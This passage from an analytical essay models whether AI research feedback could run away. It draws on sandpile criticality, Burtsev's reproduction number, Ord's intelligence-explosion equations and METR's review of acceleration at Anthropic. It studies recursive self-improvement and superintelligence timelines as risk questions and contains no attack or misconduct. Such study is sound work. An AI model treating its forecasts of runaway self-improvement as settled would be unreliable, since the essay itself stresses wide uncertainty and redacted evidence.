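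Some tasks may be harder to scale up by spending more money. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers originally spent half their time on that work, even instant coding could at most double their output. This limit would disappear if AI learned to do the other work too.

Slow training does not lower *m*. If training a model takes six months instead of three, its improvements may trigger just as many others, only later. Delay slows both bursts and runaways, and mainly helps by giving other brakes more time to act.

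The sandpile also needs a drive much slower than its avalanches, and investment in AI is not slow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 that the article covers. More revenue pays for more compute, so the drive depends partly on how successful earlier research was.

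A small change to the sandpile equations shows why this matters. In the ordinary pile, a fixed drive *h* adds to the load *E*, and the activity ρ removes some of it at a rate ε. Suppose that each unit of activity also attracts new resources at a rate κ:

dE/dt = h + κρ − ερ.

If κ is less than ε, the system still settles, but its activity is h/(ε − κ) and it ends up further above its critical point. When κ is 90% of ε, activity is ten times as high as it would be without the extra resources. If κ is greater than ε, the load rises without limit. Research that attracts more resources than it uses up would therefore not tune itself, even if it otherwise worked like a sandpile.

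Automation pushes in the same direction. Thousands of AI agents can start new lines of research at any hour, long before earlier cascades have ended. In Chu and Adami's simulations, faster seeding lowered *m* because the grid had a fixed size. But an AI company can add chips and agents, so its new projects don't have to displace the old ones.

### Whether anyone would notice the bursts

Even if all three premises were true, bursts might be hard to see. If a laboratory with *m* = 0.95 starts 400 independent lines of work per generation, the averaging formula for activity in a single generation gives a typical fluctuation of about 4%. With ten lines, it would be 23%. A large company may therefore improve its models fairly smoothly while individual ideas inside it succeed or fail dramatically.

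This effect is weaker when advances differ greatly in value. Suppose one advance in a thousand is worth a thousand ordinary ones. If advances arrive independently, their total value fluctuates about 16 times as much as it would if they were all equal. The resulting bursts in performance would come from the size of single advances, not from cascades.

Product releases can also create apparent jumps that did not happen in the research, because a company releases months of small improvements at once in a single model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an example from Anthropic. Data from unreleased models showed that the jump seen with the model Claude Mythos was part of a longer acceleration, in which progress kept its faster pace. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at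 its old rate.

### Burtsev's threshold

Burtsev studies the feedback without following individual cascades. The model tracks a single measure of AI capability and asks what happens to a small extra gain. More capable AI makes research more productive, but the gain also leaves harder problems behind. The reproduction number compares these two effects:

R = χa/σ.

The recursive gain, *a*, is the proportion by which a unit of capability could raise research productivity. χ is the fraction of that potential that survives; the rest is lost because the AI's work fails evaluation or the company never builds it into a later system. The hardening rate, σ, is the proportion by which a unit of capability makes further progress harder. If a small improvement could raise productivity by 4%, half of that survives, and the next advance becomes 1.6% harder, *R* is 1.25.

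Doubling the number of researchers speeds up both effects equally, so in the basic model it makes progress faster without changing whether a small extra gain fades (*R* below 1) or grows (*R* above 1).

The crossing itself is smooth. Just above the threshold, an extra gain grows at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ),

where *v* is the speed of research and τ is the delay before an improvement helps to produce the next. With Burtsev's reference values at the start (v = 1/24 and σ = 2) and a delay of half a year, a gain at *R* = 1.1 would take about 87 years to double. If research ran ten times as fast, it would take 12 years. With the same *R* and the same delay, no amount of extra research speed could bring the doubling time below about 3.6 years.

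Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with everything else held fixed. In these runs, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means broad competence at a chosen set of tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means substantially better performance at them. The highest *R* in each run follows from the model's formula:

| Recursive gain *a* | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
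|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The runs are more useful for comparison than for forecasting dates, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, which now looks late, and had no data from which to estimate *a*. Feedback that never came near the threshold still brought ASI forward by about 22 years. With *a* = 3, *R* barely exceeded 1 and soon fell below it again, yet AGI arrived in about half the time. The pace therefore depends more on the strength and duration of the feedback than on crossing the threshold.

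*R* eventually falls in all the runs with feedback because each research approach has a limit. Problems become harder as capability nears that limit, until the hardening rate σ outweighs the feedback. With *a* = 3, *R* is about 0.3 when capability is 80% of the way to the limit. If a new approach then doubled the distance from the starting point to the limit, *R* would jump to about 1.8. Progress could therefore come in repeated supercritical episodes, each ending when its approach is exhausted. Unlike self-organized criticality, the model has no mechanism that returns *R* to 1.

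Physical limits may stop growth sooner. In Burtsev's illustration, ASI needs 100 times as much effective compute as AGI, and available compute grows by about 25% a year. Without spare capacity at the start, the extra compute would take nearly 20 years to build. But compute for notable models has recently grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the increase would take just over three years.

A group of companies can also be supercritical when each company alone is subcritical, because one company's idea can improve the tools at another, which can then produce a better method for the first to use. Suppose three laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6, and each also receives 0.25 from each of the other two. The combined *R* is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. In Burtsev's comparison, a group of closed laboratories took 6.1 years to go from AGI to ASI. An open network of laboratories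 that were each subcritical took 2.8 years, with 20% less research effort. Someone studying only one company could therefore miss a runaway across the industry.

### Why Burtsev's ratio is not the branching number

*R* and *m* both have a threshold at 1, but they measure different things. Suppose a field makes ten improvements a year, and each one raises research productivity by 1.2% and makes further improvements 1% harder, so *R* is 1.2. One extra improvement then raises the pace from 10 to about 10.02 improvements a year.

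Over the next year, the extra improvement triggers about 0.12 others, while 0.10 others become too hard to find. Over one year, *m* is therefore 0.12, or 0.02 after subtracting the lost discoveries. The field is still above Burtsev's threshold because the small benefit lasts indefinitely and grows as the pace rises. The field's branching number depends on the period over which it is counted.

The threshold also means something different for *R* than for *m*. When *R* is exactly 1, an extra improvement gives the field a lead that neither grows nor fades, whereas when *m* is exactly 1, each event triggers one more on average and cascades of all sizes occur. Burtsev's model has no randomness, so it does not predict cascade sizes. An estimate of *R* near 1 would therefore not be evidence for power-law bursts.

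### The case for runaway growth

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that progress in AI software could run away even if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, making the models more efficient lets a company run more copies on the same chips, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. The extra copies can then improve the software further.

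The philosopher Toby Ord sets out an economic model of this process in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If *A* is the efficiency of the software and *C* is the compute for research, then AI labour is their product, *CA*, and

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With fixed compute, growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. If capability is the logarithm of *A*, Burtsev's *R* for this model is λ/β, so *R* = 1 is the same threshold as λ = β.

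With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 15 years. But the first five years would bring only about six doublings, compared with five at a constant pace. If λ were 0.4 instead, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last. A small difference in the exponents determines whether growth runs away, but it would take years to see in the data.

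Eth and Davidson thought that past gains in AI software made a λ above β plausible. But human researchers made those gains with growing amounts of compute, so they may not show what AI labour could achieve with a fixed supply. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence. Greater efficiency allows many copies of a researcher to run, each using little compute, but they might not be able to invent a smarter one.

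The technology writer Ramez Naam has objected that the difficulty of designing a smarter mind may grow faster than intelligence does. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and progress has stayed roughly exponential, so a feedback loop does not have to run away. But human engineers did most of the difficult thinking, so that loop is weak evidence about one in which AI does all of it.

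The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects that self-improvement is much weaker in practice, because much of AI research is too broad and messy to automate as a single task and adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns. In Burtsev's terms, χ would be low. This is probably the stronger objection for the next few years, although it weakens as AI learns to do more of the messy work. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

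### Why a runaway need not reach infinity

Models like the one above assume that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. When growth in these models accelerates, the curve often approaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. Ord shows that this result depends on ignoring the generation time, the delay between one improvement and the next one it helps to produce.

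If a system starts with a capability of 1 and improves continuously at a rate equal to the square of its capability, its capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If it instead improves in rounds that each take one unit of time, gaining the square of its current capability in each round, its capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period.

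An asymptote requires rounds to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making faster computers, and each doubling in speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

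Capability can grow without limit by a finite date only if the rounds of research shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their total length has no limit, so no finite gain per round is large enough. If they take 1 year, 1/4 year, 1/9 year and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months, and adding the same fixed amount of capability in each round is enough.

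Real rounds probably have a minimum length. Ord's examples range from decades (developing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips) to months (improving the main training process) to seconds (changing the software around a finished model). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so on their own they would soon run out of improvements.

Even if Solomonoff's doublings stopped getting faster once they took a month, computers would still become about 4,000 times faster every year, so a minimum length would not make the growth harmless. Ord thinks an explosion might begin as exponential growth at a human pace, speed up as AI shortened the generation time, continue as a much faster exponential, and then level off at some limit.

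The early data might not reveal how the growth would end. A system that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue that pattern forever without reaching infinity, even though it may look as if it is approaching it. Some measures also become infinite for unremarkable reasons. If a model stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only risen to 100%.

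Ord's argument therefore changes what we should expect a runaway to look like if research crosses the critical point, but has little bearing on whether it will cross. The argument also makes the generation time one of the most useful things to measure, and Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

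The main measurement uses an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

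METR's assessment says Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, giving as its reason that it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need these figures, among others, to estimate Burtsev's *R*.

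AI's role in the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but companies also use compute for experiments. When Tadepalli assumes that this research compute grew in proportion to the help from AI, AI's direct share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. This may matter less for cascades, because if AI made experiments more valuable and Anthropic bought more compute as a result, the earlier improvements still helped to trigger the later ones.

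Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Training compute also contributes to progress, so software progress must have sped up by about 2 to 3 times. In a simple model where labour and research compute matter equally, effective labour must grow by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

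These figures can support either side of the argument about runaway growth. If ten times as much effective labour only doubles the pace of research, then research already faces strong limits. But Cotra warns that better models may speed up researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly new models increase effective labour, and a single figure for the past year cannot show that.

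A subcritical system can double its pace. In a branching process, raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the number of events that each seed eventually produces, from two to four, while leaving the system well below the critical point. The pace would then settle at its new level. A supercritical system could show the same doubling early on and then keep accelerating. Anthropic could also be in a temporary episode, but if so, it had not ended by October 2026.

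A strictly constant pace fits the data poorly, but the data do not show that anything holds research near the critical point. They measure Anthropic's total progress, so we cannot infer the sizes of individual cascades from them.

Companies may also recognize an acceleration only after it has begun. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra describes this threshold as twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra concludes from METR's findings that it already had.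 This threshold concerns the pace of progress, so meeting it does not mean that *R* is above 1.

The next measurements may be harder to make. METR says that models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

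### What each possibility predicts

Leads between laboratories could help to show whether AI research is subcritical or supercritical. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain at one laboratory fades in a subcritical system and grows in a supercritical one. Leads are safer to measure in months than in benchmark points, because a gap in points can widen when progress speeds up. If two laboratories follow the same path three months apart, doubling the pace roughly doubles the gap in capability, even though the lead is still three months.

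The dates and sizes of individual improvements would also be more useful than the dates of product releases. Even with such records, researchers couldn't tell a lasting runaway from a temporary supercritical episode until the episode ended. The predictions below assume that researchers can track individual improvements, because averaging could make a near-critical system look as smooth as a subcritical one.

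| Case | Average pace | Jump sizes | Waiting times | Spread between laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held near criticality | Roughly steady over long periods, with busy and quiet spells | Cascades of all sizes, up to a cutoff | Short within bursts, long and irregular between them | Leads appear after large bursts and later shrink |
| Supercritical | Keeps rising until an outside limit stops it | Gains from one generation to the next grow | Become shorter, down to the minimum generation time | Leads grow if gains stay private; laboratories rise together if they share them |
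| Repeated supercritical episodes | Rises with each new research approach, then slows | Large total gains, with sizes that depend on how much each approach has to offer | Short during an episode, long between new approaches | Widens when one laboratory finds a new approach, then narrows as others adopt it |
| Subcritical with unequal advances | Follows researchers, money and compute, with a limited boost from AI | A few very large single advances, each with few descendants | Random, with little clustering once inputs are taken into account | Lucky laboratories gain temporary leads |
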